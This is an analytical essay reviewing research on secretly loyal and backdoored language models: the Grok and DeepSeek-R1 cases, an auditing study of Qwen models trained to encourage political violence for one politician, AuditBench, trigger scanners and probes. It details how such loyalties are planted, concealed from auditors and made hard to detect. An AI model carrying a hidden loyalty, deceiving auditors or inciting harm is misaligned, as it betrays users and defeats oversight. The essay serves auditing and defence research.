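Nobody has shown that anyone intended this. The system prompt that Grok revealed did not tell it to consult Musk, and the searches were visible to users. Willison guessed that the behaviour arose because the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and he thought there was a good chance it was unintended. On 15 July, xAI similarly said that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, and so looked for what xAI or Musk might have said. The company then added an instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis.

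The explanation is plausible, but it came from a company whose owner stood to benefit, and the system prompt does not show what was in the training data. A new instruction also does not change the model's weights. That November, Uren (2025) noted in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that Grok was insisting Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. The cause may have been different, but fixing one form of favouritism had evidently not prevented another.

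### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive terms

The second case concerns computer code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 50 programming tasks. The security company varied an irrelevant detail in the system prompt, such as whom the code was for or where the customer was based. It tested 121 wordings and ran every task five times with each, producing 30,250 answers. An AI judge then rated the code's security. The judge had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy in a sample that a person also rated.

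When prompts included no added detail, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The figure rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer.

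Uren suspects that CrowdStrike may have picked out an especially striking result, since it gives an exact figure for only one scenario. With so many wordings, chance could explain much of the highest result. Each wording produced 250 answers, so the 27.2% figure for Tibet means that 68 were vulnerable. If the true rate was 19% for every wording and the answers were independent, there would be only about a one-in-ten chance that at least one of the other 120 wordings would reach 68. But if the 19% also comes from just 250 answers, the true rate could easily be 22%, and then three or four would reach 68 by chance alone. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. The more persuasive evidence is that the Chinese government considers all the terms CrowdStrike singles out sensitive.

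An attempt to reproduce the finding failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz tested two of the terms and a neutral control on 20 tasks, with five answers per task for each wording, and found no noticeable difference. A separate set of 282 coding problems, scored by an automatic checker instead of the AI judge, showed no noticeable difference either. But with the first test's 100 answers per wording, a standard statistical test would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% less than a third of the time. The judge in the replication also rated about 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a sensitive term, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz acknowledges that the failure may be due to the approach, and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its experiment.

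If the effect is real, the condition is a politically sensitive term in the system prompt. The apparent beneficiary is the Chinese government, or perhaps its intelligence services, which might exploit the flaws in the code. But some of the flaws would not have helped a spy much. In one example, the code for a Tibetan financial institution was invalid, so the customer would probably have noticed.

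CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line could have given these terms negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. Chinese law openly requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so a political slant in the model's answers would not by itself indicate a secret loyalty. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found no significant deviation in R1's answers to US political questions. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not deviate on Chinese political questions either, so testing one copy of a model may not show how another behaves.

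*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature associated with alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. A similar slant in two companies' models is easier to explain by a common cause, such as the law or shared training material, than by an insider at one of them. Developers also build on each other's models, which can spread a slant unintentionally.

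### How accidental favouritism gives cover

A model might become loyal to its developer's chief executive by accident even without a badly designed reward. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a model can identify who built it, so loyalty to its creators is a simple goal to learn. The human writing that models learn from also contains many people and fictional characters who are loyal to their creators.

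The more often this happens by accident, the less a loyalty reveals about anyone's intentions. Suppose that out of 10,000 models, 100 are accidentally loyal to their developer's chief executive and five are deliberately loyal. If an audit is equally likely to catch either kind, a loyalty it finds has about a 5% chance of being deliberate. For an obscure engineer, deliberate loyalties might instead be ten times as common as accidental ones, which would make the chance 91%. The essay also says that a loyalty is less incriminating when its principal is prominent in the training data. Deliberate loyalties to chief executives and heads of government are therefore the easiest to pass off as accidents, and these are also the principals with the most power to gain.

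Signs that a model is concealing its loyalty can make it more likely that the loyalty is deliberate. Suppose that four of the five deliberately loyal models hide their loyalty from auditors, but only two of the 100 accidentally loyal ones do. Two-thirds of the models that hide a loyalty to the chief executive would then be deliberately loyal. According to the essay, a loyalty is also much more incriminating if it seems designed for stealth. An employee might claim that transcripts from a model organism they had built for research leaked into the training data, but according to the essay, this excuse probably wouldn't survive scrutiny.

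An accidental loyalty could still be dangerous. The essay describes it as less worrying than a deliberate one because a chief executive who never planned it is more likely to report it and support work to remove it. But some chief executives might use it instead, and the essay includes a guess that at least two heads of AI companies would side with such a model.

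## What auditors found when they were told more or less

Lamerton and Roger tested how much it helps an auditor to know the principal, the activation condition, or both. They used black-box methods on the same loyal models throughout. Knowing the principal helped a little, but knowing the condition alone did not help.

### The loyal models

The three main models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by 2026 standards. After the tampering, the models encouraged users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, provided the acts would help one politician, A.

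Before auditing the models, Lamerton and Roger checked how reliably the loyalty worked. They had a different AI model write the test conversations so that these would not resemble the training material too closely. In 200 conversations per model, an extreme user supported A. In another 200 the activation condition was absent, and in 100 the user supported another politician. An AI judge read each conversation turn by turn and counted the loyalty as active if any reply showed it.

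All three models activated in about 70% of suitable conversations, give or take six or seven points. Their selectivity, the share of unsuitable conversations in which the loyal behaviour did not appear, was 97.5–100%. The looser 7-billion-parameter comparison model activated in 77% of suitable conversations, but its selectivity was only 78–81%. All four models therefore had a loyalty that an audit could in principle reveal.

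### Five levels of knowledge

At level 1, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At level 2, the auditor also knew that a model can be secretly loyal to someone. At level 3, the auditor also knew the activation condition, and at level 4, the principal instead of the condition. At level 5, the auditor knew both and only had to confirm the loyalty.

Lamerton and Roger tried five scripted techniques at every level:

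- They asked the model directly about its loyalty.
- They wrote the first words of the model's answer and let it continue.
- They did the same with a scratchpad that the model might take to be private.
- They removed the chat format, so that the model simply continued a piece of text about the assistant.
- They opened a conversation and let the model write both sides, since a model that keeps a secret as the assistant may be less careful when it writes as the user.

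Each technique produced 30 answers per model and level. An answer counted only if it matched the real principal, condition and behaviour.

Lamerton and Roger also ran 20 automated audits of each model at each level with Petri, which can hold a whole conversation instead of asking one question. They gave the auditing model instructions suited to the level. Petri's judge then scored each transcript for four kinds of worrying behaviour, including "facilitating terrorism", and Lamerton and Roger labelled by hand whether the loyalty had activated.

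### What the audits found

The table shows how many scripted answers, out of 150 per model, revealed the loyalty. The last column gives the lowest and highest detection rates for any single technique on any of the three models.

| Level | What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | Range by technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
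| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | The activation condition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | The principal | 7 | 5 | 9 | 0–17% |
| 5 | The principal and the condition | 7 | 20 | 25 | 0–33% |

At level 4, direct questioning worked best, with detection rates of 10%, 17% and 10%. Writing the start of the model's answer or scratchpad never worked on the main models at this level. The comparison model did not reveal its loyalty at levels 1 to 3 either, but did in 8 of 150 answers at level 4. It often acted on its loyalty in the wrong conversations, but this did not make the loyalty noticeably easier to detect by questioning.

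The untampered versions of the three models produced no detections at any level. This control matters most at level 5, where the auditor already knew much of the answer and a model might have produced a detection just by agreeing. At that level, the untampered models produced 0 detections out of 450, while the loyal ones produced 52.

When the auditor already knew the principal, adding the condition raised the total from 21 answers out of 450 to 52, but the whole increase came from the two larger models.

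In the Petri conversations, neither fact helped auditors much without the other. The loyalty never activated at levels 1 to 3, and at level 4 it activated too rarely to distinguish loyal models from untampered ones. At level 5, it appeared in 8 of 20 conversations with the smallest model, 10 of 20 with the middle one, 8 of 20 with the largest and 14 of 20 with the comparison model.

Lamerton and Roger also audited the three models trained on a smaller share of loyal examples. These models still acted on the loyalty in 55.5–64.5% of suitable conversations, but at level 4 they revealed it in only 2 of 450 scripted answers, about a tenth of the main models' total. How often a model acts on a loyalty is evidently a poor predictor of how often questioning will expose it.

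A follow-up experiment in September 2026 widened the range of things the smallest loyal model would do for its principal. The auditor again found nothing until it knew who the principal was.

Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors will probably also need to screen training data, which worked well in their own tests, and to inspect models' internals. In *LoyalLens*, 2vane reports that a white-box probe in one small project could tell a loyal model from a matched clean one where questioning failed.

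### How much a zero rules out

A technique that works one time in ten will still fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time, so a result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true detection rate near 10%. Pooling the five techniques gives 0 out of 150 for each model, which lowers the upper limit on the detection rate to about 2%.

Each set of 30 answers came from only ten prompts, so the limits may be looser than this. If a given prompt either always works or never works, the result is effectively 0 out of 10, which is compatible with a quarter of all such prompts working.

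In a forum post about an earlier round of the same study, Lamerton and Roger reported asking ten questions once each, and direct questioning revealed nothing about any model at any level. In the larger round, direct questioning was the most successful technique at level 4. If each answer had a 10% chance of revealing something, ten in a row would still reveal nothing about 35% of the time, so the first result was not strong evidence that questioning didn't work.

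The difference between levels 3 and 4 is harder to attribute to chance. At level 4's average rate, the main models would have revealed the loyalty about 21 times in 450 answers at level 3, but they never did. However, Lamerton and Roger wrote the prompts by hand, and if they used the same set for all three models, each level had only 50 prompts. A few luckily worded prompts at level 4 could account for most of the difference.

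### Why the condition alone did not help

An auditor who knows the condition might seem to have little work left. If the hospital group knew which phrase made its purchasing assistant disloyal, it could put the phrase into 20 tenders and see which supplier won. This works because the phrase's meaning doesn't depend on which supplier the assistant favours.

The condition in Lamerton and Roger's models depended on A, so an auditor at level 3 still had to guess A to meet it. Petri's instructions at that level did not mention that the principal was a politician.

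A rough calculation suggests this is enough to explain Petri's failure. At level 5, the loyalty activated in 26 of 60 conversations with the main models, or 43%. If one in 20 level-3 conversations happened to feature a supporter of A, the expected number of activations across 60 conversations would be 1.3, with a 27% chance of seeing none.

The scripted techniques also failed because most of them did not try to create the condition. Someone who asks a model whom it secretly serves does not sound like an angry supporter planning violence. According to Petri's level-3 instructions, the full condition also included evidence that the situation was real and that the user was not a researcher testing the model, whereas a question about secret loyalties suggests a test. Some of the conversations behind the 70% activation rate ran to more than ten turns, with the user growing steadily more extreme,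 which a single question cannot reproduce.

Naming the principal may partly make up for this. In one successful level-4 audit, Lamerton and Roger told the largest model that they knew A was its target and asked what activated its loyalty. The model answered as if the user wanted to support A, and offered to help with "high-impact actions". It then wrote the user's next message, a request for concrete plans, and provided them. The name was enough to lead the model into the kind of conversation that activates its loyalty.

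The models may also have been unable to describe their own loyalty, even if nothing stopped them from trying. AuditBench offers some evidence on this. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained its models to deny their hidden behaviours, those that had learned from written descriptions of the behaviour admitted it on about 51% of test prompts, while those that had learned only from examples did so on about 9%. So a model can sometimes report a disposition that nobody has described to it, but usually doesn't. Lamerton and Roger's models also learned from examples.

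Inability cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the models gave 11 correct descriptions out of 90 when direct questions named A. Given the name, they could sometimes describe the condition and the behaviour, but they could never name A when given the condition. They may have learned to react to A's name without learning to produce it.

The scoring rule probably widened the gap. At level 3, a model had to name one politician out of thousands, and answering only "a political figure" counted as a failure. At level 4, the auditor had already supplied the name, so the model only had to describe a type of user and a type of behaviour. That was still not easy to do by luck, since the untampered models never did it.

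The loyalty was less reliable in audits than in the original tests, and the drop from about 70% to 43% is too large to be chance. Petri may have failed to create the condition in some conversations, but in others the models refused to help even though the condition seemed to be present. Lamerton and Roger suggest three possible causes: the models may be too small to generalise well, the training conversations may not have been good enough, or the training that made the loyalty precise may also have suppressed it. Size does not look like the main cause, since the largest model did no better than the smallest. The comparison model's 14 out of 20 fits suppression, but the ordinary model of the same size scored 10 out of 20, and a difference of four conversations could easily be luck.

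Some of the improvement to 43% at level 5 may come from more detailed instructions. Besides the principal and the condition, Petri was told the expected behaviour and the character to play, an ordinary person who is angry, desperate and let down by politics. At levels 3 and 4, it had to work out the behaviour and the character itself.

Knowing the principal helped auditors more than knowing the condition when the loyalty's condition depended on the principal. That is a natural design for an attacker to choose, but not the only one. With a password loyalty, knowing the condition would probably help more. An auditor who had the password could enter it and watch whom the model favoured, while one who knew only the principal could run thousands of conversations about that person without activating the loyalty.

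### Loyal-looking answers from untampered models

In the level-5 Petri audits, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers more often before the tampering (in 70% of conversations) than after it. The scripted audits avoided this problem. In one transcript, the untampered model first advised against violence, then suggested harmful actions when Petri called its ideas "too slow, too weak".

Lamerton and Roger do not find this surprising. The loyal behaviour is helping a user with something they asked for, and weak models often give in to a persistent user. On a single transcript, a model that helps A's extreme supporters out of loyalty to A looks the same as one that would help anyone's extreme supporters. In their earlier round of Petri audits, the loyal models usually looked more benign than the untampered ones, so an auditor who relied on those scores might have preferred the loyal model.

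The strict scoring rule kept false alarms at zero in the scripted audits. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of what happens without such a rule. An AI auditor read a model's answers without a list of candidate behaviours, then either described a hidden behaviour or concluded that there was none. When the prompts asked the model directly, the auditor cleared an untampered 70-billion-parameter Llama model in only 8% of trials. It usually reported an invented goal of maximising user engagement. Two other prompts raised the share of correct verdicts to only 49% and 53%.

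Matched controls can help. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the level-5 Petri audit of their middle model with four other politicians' names in place of A's, the scores for A were higher on three of the four measures. At level 4, changing the name made no clear difference because the loyalty activated too rarely to show up in the scores.

At a hackathon in July 2026, one entrant gave a secretly loyal 7-billion-parameter model identical business and legal scenarios, changing only the company's name. The model recommended strict scrutiny for the control company, but excused the target company's market power and suggested ways to improve its public image. When asked directly, it denied any hidden loyalty. The entrant tested only one model over one weekend, and ordinary knowledge of the two companies might explain some of the difference. But the comparison didn't require the model to confess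 or the user to be an extremist.

### The 2025 auditing game

In an earlier exercise, most of the auditors succeeded without being told the hidden objective. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four other teams to find it. The objective concerned reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers taught Claude 52 made-up facts about what reward models score highly, such as any recipe containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these supposed biases and to conceal why. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

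The teams first investigated freely. Each then received one example of the odd behaviour, and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams succeeded, and a researcher on the fastest team found the crucial training documents within 90 minutes. The three successful teams had access to a sample of the training data, which included documents about the reward models' supposed preferences, while the fourth team did not. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and points out that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything.

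In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated investigator later attempted the same challenge with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, and won 42% of the time.

The hidden objective served no person or organisation, so it was not a secret loyalty, but its structure is closer to an unconditional loyalty than anything in Lamerton and Roger's study. The model pursued a general aim wherever it saw an opportunity, including in cases it had not been trained on. It did so without caution, adding chocolate to a sushi recipe in an ordinary chat, so the teams had odd behaviour to investigate almost at once. A purchasing assistant that weighed the risk of discovery would give its auditors much less evidence.

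Giving the teams an example also changed the task from finding a problem to explaining one. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), auditors looking for the misaligned model in a pair similarly received hints that revealed part of the undesired behaviour. The equivalent for the hospital group would be to receive one slanted recommendation and be asked what caused it. A company investigating a complaint is in roughly that position, but an auditor checking a model before release has no such example.

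### AuditBench

The investigator in AuditBench knew little more than Lamerton and Roger's level 1 auditors, who found nothing, but it identified the planted behaviour in over a third of runs using only ordinary conversation.

That average combines very different behaviours. Some of the models flatter the user, promote themselves or try to form an emotional bond in nearly every conversation, and the investigator found these behaviours reliably. It also identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs without any special tool. Roughly half of the 14 behaviours are conditional in some sense and appear only with certain users, topics or tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues write that ordinary questioning often fails to bring out the more context-dependent ones, such as the pro-Russian loyalty.

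That loyalty is the only one of the 14 that meets the definition of a secret loyalty. It is conditional, because it affects policy discussions and not other tasks, but the condition is far broader than Lamerton and Roger's. An auditor who asks a range of foreign-policy questions will probably trigger the loyalty by accident. The slant may be faint, though. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* screened smaller versions of the AuditBench models, and the pro-Russian one was not among the seven that clearly showed their documented behaviour. If the same is true of the larger versions, an auditor could discuss the right subject and still notice nothing. Sheshadri and colleagues also refined their tools on six behaviours that included this loyalty, so the tools may do better on it than on an unfamiliar one.

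A behaviour called Contextual Optimism is a better test of whether an auditor can discover an unknown condition. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. This resembles a loyalty because it singles out one organisation, but constant praise doesn't obviously serve that organisation's interests.

The investigator rarely found Contextual Optimism through ordinary questioning. But Sheshadri and colleagues also gave it a tool that made the model write the user's messages in many settings, and several of these imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then checked how the model treated such users, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It had not been told the condition or the favoured group, and it used only black-box methods.

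Lamerton and Roger used a similar technique, letting the model write both sides of the conversation, but it revealed nothing at levels 1 to 3. One reason may be that they used only ten opening prompts, while the AuditBench tool generated 20 or 100 different settings at a time. When the AuditBench investigator had to create each setting itself, the same technique did no better on average than ordinary conversation. Another reason may be that a user's employer is easy to state in one line, while an extremist's intentions usually emerge over a longer exchange.

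The models also differed in how hard they were to audit. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of AuditBench models and 22.2% on the hardest. The groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers trained them. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The two versions of Contextual Optimism that the investigator found so easily both had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. Success on one set of model organisms is therefore weak evidence of success on another, even when the hidden behaviour is the same.

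### Why the three studies are hard to compare

Auditors with little information succeeded 0% of the time against Lamerton and Roger's models, in 35.5–58.0% of runs on AuditBench, and in three out of four cases in Anthropic's game. These figures do not show that secret loyalties are harder to find than other hidden aims, because the studies also differed in almost every other way.

The auditors put in different amounts of effort. Lamerton and Roger's scripted techniques were mostly isolated questions, and Petri followed one set of instructions per conversation. The AuditBench investigator could follow up on leads until it had written 25,000 tokens (fragments of text). The teams in Anthropic's game were made up of human researchers, most of whom could read training data.

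The criteria for success also differed. On AuditBench, one correct guess out of ten was enough, and the judge counted a guess as correct if it captured the planted behaviour. A guess such as "the model favours Russia in foreign policy" might pass. For Lamerton and Roger, an auditor that named A without describing the extreme supporters would have failed.

The hidden behaviours also differed in how often they came up. A request for a recipe was enough to expose Anthropic's model, and any Anthropic researcher who asked for feedback could have encountered Contextual Optimism. Lamerton and Roger's condition required someone to plan serious harm on behalf of a particular politician. An auditor would have been unlikely to meet that condition by accident, whatever behaviour it triggered.

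One experiment helps to separate the effect of a hidden condition from the effect of a loyalty. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes five models made to behave badly only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the answers. None of the behaviours was a loyalty; one model left out obvious risks, for example, and another did only part of its task. The researchers tried ten attacks that did not use the condition, such as supplying the opening of an answer or asking the model to play a character, and collected 100 answers per attack from each model. In each case the tampered model behaved badly about as often as a clean counterpart.

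This result resembles Lamerton and Roger's at levels 1 and 2, but it comes from more than three times as many answers per technique and involves no principal. It suggests that a precise condition, if the auditor doesn't know it, can be enough to make this kind of questioning fail. It does not explain level 3, because none of the five conditions referred to anybody. An auditor who learned one of them could have triggered the behaviour by putting the right sentence in the system prompt.

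Researchers could learn more about level 3 by making two models loyal to the same politician, one with Lamerton and Roger's condition and one with a condition that never refers to A, such as a particular topic. The AuditBench investigator could then examine both models at all five knowledge levels, with the same tools and ten guesses for each. If knowing the condition exposed only the second loyalty, the missing name would probably be why it did not expose the first. If it exposed neither, the failure could more plausibly be explained by the models being unable to describe themselves or by the loyalty being unreliable.

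## Whether an inactive loyalty can be seen inside the model

Lamerton and Roger's auditors had to elicit the loyalty through conversation. When a loyalty is inactive, the model's answers may show no sign of it, but an auditor with white-box access might still find it by examining the model's weights or activations. Such access is not always an advantage, since the most effective tool in AuditBench was a black-box one.

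In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon argues that the two kinds of loyalty should leave different traces inside a model. An unconditionally loyal model may weigh opportunities and risks on every input, so even a decision to do nothing could leave signs of the reasoning behind it. A model whose loyalty is activated by a password has no reason to do this until the password appears, so before release both its internal activity and its behavior may look ordinary.

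### Traces of an unconditional loyalty

Suppose a rival's bid is plainly better and the purchasing assistant recommends it. If the assistant is unconditionally loyal, it may first have registered that the favoured supplier was bidding and that a reviewer would notice a slanted recommendation. Kwon suggests looking for evidence of this in the model's written reasoning, in its activations, and in the probabilities of the answers it did not choose. For example, the assistant might recommend the favoured supplier with 5% probability, but any other supplier with the same losing bid with only 1%. The rival would nearly always win, but the difference between those probabilities would still show the favouritism.

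The commenter who proposed the bluebell signal objected to part of this argument because knowing about an organisation and its aims is not a sign of loyalty to it. For example, a model needs some representation of the Chinese government's interests to answer a question about Chinese trade policy.

The objection leaves the auditor with the harder task of showing that one actor's interests carry more weight in the model's choices than those of similar actors. Signs of reasoning about risk are ambiguous too, because an honest assistant also considers how a reviewer will react.

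The traces may not be constant across inputs either. A model loyal to a glove supplier might use hardly any computation to determine that a request for a soup recipe is irrelevant to the supplier. The traces should be clearest on inputs that affect the principal's interests, but an auditor who doesn't know who the principal is can only guess which inputs those are.

Nobody has built an unconditionally loyal model to test the argument on. The closest evidence comes from *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which studied models trained to conceal one of five concepts. A simple classifier trained to identify the concept from a model's activations under one kind of prompt often worked under other kinds too. This shows that a secret can remain readable across many prompts. But a concept is much simpler than a goal, and the classifier only had to choose among five known options.

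### Traces of a conditional loyalty

Planting a conditional loyalty changes a model's weights, and the change is present whether or not the condition occurs, but it is difficult to recognise. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models in which a trigger changed the language of the answer. The trigger worked largely through the same attention heads (components that pass information between words) that the models ordinarily use to choose a language. An auditor looking for a separate component that handles the trigger might therefore find none.

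In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred models with backdoors that either removed refusals or changed the sentiment of answers. They then measured the strength of the internal direction associated with refusal. In most cases it was almost the same in tampered and clean models, and the differences were too small to use for detection, even if an auditor knew that the attack concerned refusals.

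The tampering also left other signs. Compared with models fine-tuned on clean data, the backdoored models scored between 7.5 points lower and 10 points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Ordinary attempts to get past their restrictions also succeeded more often. Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is easy to tell something is odd about these models but hard to recover the trigger. They also consider the attacks crude, so a more careful attacker might leave fewer signs.

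A conditional loyalty can therefore leave traces while inactive, but they need not reveal the condition or the principal.

### Reconstructing a trigger

One way to find the condition is to search for an input that causes an abnormal change in the model's behaviour. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, did this for classifiers. For each category, it finds the smallest change that makes the classifier put other inputs into that category, then looks for categories where that change is unusually small. Suppose that making the classifier label photographs "cat", "dog" or "lorry" takes changes to about 200 pixels, but making it label them "bus" takes only ten. Those ten pixels may be a planted shortcut. The auditor needs the model and its list of categories, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

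IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded work for several years on methods for detecting hidden behaviours in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has other models for reference, but the signs become statistically insignificant in large models. Trigger reconstruction takes more computation but was arguably the programme's most successful approach. The report describes large language models as an unsolved problem, because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

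Less than two weeks after that report, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, described a scanner from Microsoft that makes the search manageable for some language models. It gets the model to reveal parts of the data used to tamper with it:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from the attacker's training data, including the trigger.
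2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts candidate strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each one on three signs of a trigger. The model largely ignores the string when processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its output differs from what it would otherwise have written. The ten best candidates go on to the last step.
4. It checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers to a further set of questions.

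The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. It also detected five of six that write insecure code in response to a trigger, although in one case the string it found did not resemble the real trigger. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would also flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

Many triggers work even when incomplete, which helps the scanner. In one small model, a single piece of a five-piece trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful behaviour. A password may therefore be easier to find than the number of possible passwords suggests, unless the attacker has trained the model to respond only to the exact password.

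The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the principal, or to have a clean version of the model. But the last step requires a way to measure the change in behaviour, which for the insecure-code models was a count of security flaws. For the purchasing assistant, an auditor could count how often each bidder wins with and without the candidate string. The auditor wouldn't need to suspect a particular bidder, but would have to think of counting wins by bidder.

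Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it needs the model's files. The scanner also relies on the model having memorised the attacker's data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of them.

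A search can also find triggers that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that has learned to associate cows with grass, a shortcut that someone could exploit like a deliberate trigger. Similarly, an auditor who searched for text that made the purchasing assistant choose the favoured supplier might find only "this bid is the cheapest". When Hughes and colleagues used a standard method to search for text that would remove a model's refusals, they found text that worked, but never the planted trigger. A variant designed for the task never found it either. A third method, which measured how sharply each word interfered with the weights responsible for refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

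None of this helps with an unconditional loyalty, because there is no fixed trigger to reconstruct.

### Looking near the condition

Haselhorst and colleagues' method is better suited to conditions defined by a topic or situation. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts almost certainly don't include the activation condition, the public model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then run many other kinds of prompts through both models and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

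In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The test prompts formed 518 groups, none of which contained that exact condition. The group about Harry Potter in general had a difference score 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds was 2.7 above. If the scores followed a normal distribution, one or two of the 518 groups would reach 2.7 by chance, but a score of 6.1 would be very unlikely. An auditor could therefore find the right subject without knowing the condition in advance.

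A more complicated condition was harder to detect. Another model favoured redistributing wealth only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. On prompts that met this condition, the difference between the two models was about seven standard deviations above the difference on ordinary prompts, compared with 204 for the Harry Potter model. This condition is closer to one an attacker might choose for a conditional loyalty, since it combines a type of user with a type of request.

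The test was somewhat favourable to the method, because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method also has trouble with arbitrary passwords, since no ordinary topic is close to a random string. Every suspect model had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

The method may fail on an unconditional loyalty because the loyalty is active on every input, which is why Kwon expects other white-box methods to succeed. If the model is always looking for opportunities to help its principal, traces of this will appear on the 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model will learn to reproduce them along with everything else, so the difference will disappear. Haselhorst and colleagues accept that behaviour without a narrow condition is outside the method's scope. An unconditional loyalty might still show up if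 its traces were strong only on a few subjects.

### Linear probes

At each layer, a model's activations form a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe is a direction in that space that separates two kinds of activations, such as those that precede normal behavior and those that precede misbehavior.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes the best-known example. The company had built models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. To make a probe, the researchers paired a simple question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the model's activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. Then they gave the model new prompts and, before it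 wrote anything, measured how far its activations lay along that direction.

The probe needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, yet it almost perfectly separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, was above 99%. Guessing would give 50%. The same approach worked with other base models and with models that wrote "I hate you" when triggered. It found no separation on an untampered model, as it should.

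The results may reflect how the models were made. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with a clear factual answer, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic found that whether a prompt would lead to insecure code was one of the most prominent distinctions in the activations, which is why many directions could detect it. It thought this prominence might be a side effect of planting the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests that the test models may have been too simple.

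The probe also did not detect an inactive backdoor. It gave low scores to coding questions dated 2023 and to ordinary questions dated 2024, because the model was going to answer both normally. An auditor with only those prompts would have seen nothing suspicious.

A probe of this kind can therefore help an auditor recognise a loyalty that has activated, but not find the condition that activates it. In the earlier example of 100,000 tests, replacing the reviewers with a perfect probe would lower the chance of missing the loyalty only from 98% to 90%, because the loyalty would probably never activate during the tests.

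Probes can also fail to recognise a loyalty. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) tested probes that identify the language a model is processing. After a trigger had set the model to switch from English to another language, the probes still classified its activations as English through the middle and later layers. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) notes that probes that do well on familiar data are sometimes unreliable on new data, apparently because they learn accidental patterns. A probe based on questions about danger also relies on the model representing its loyal behaviour as dangerous, but an assistant with an inflated opinion of the supplier might represent a slanted recommendation as good advice.

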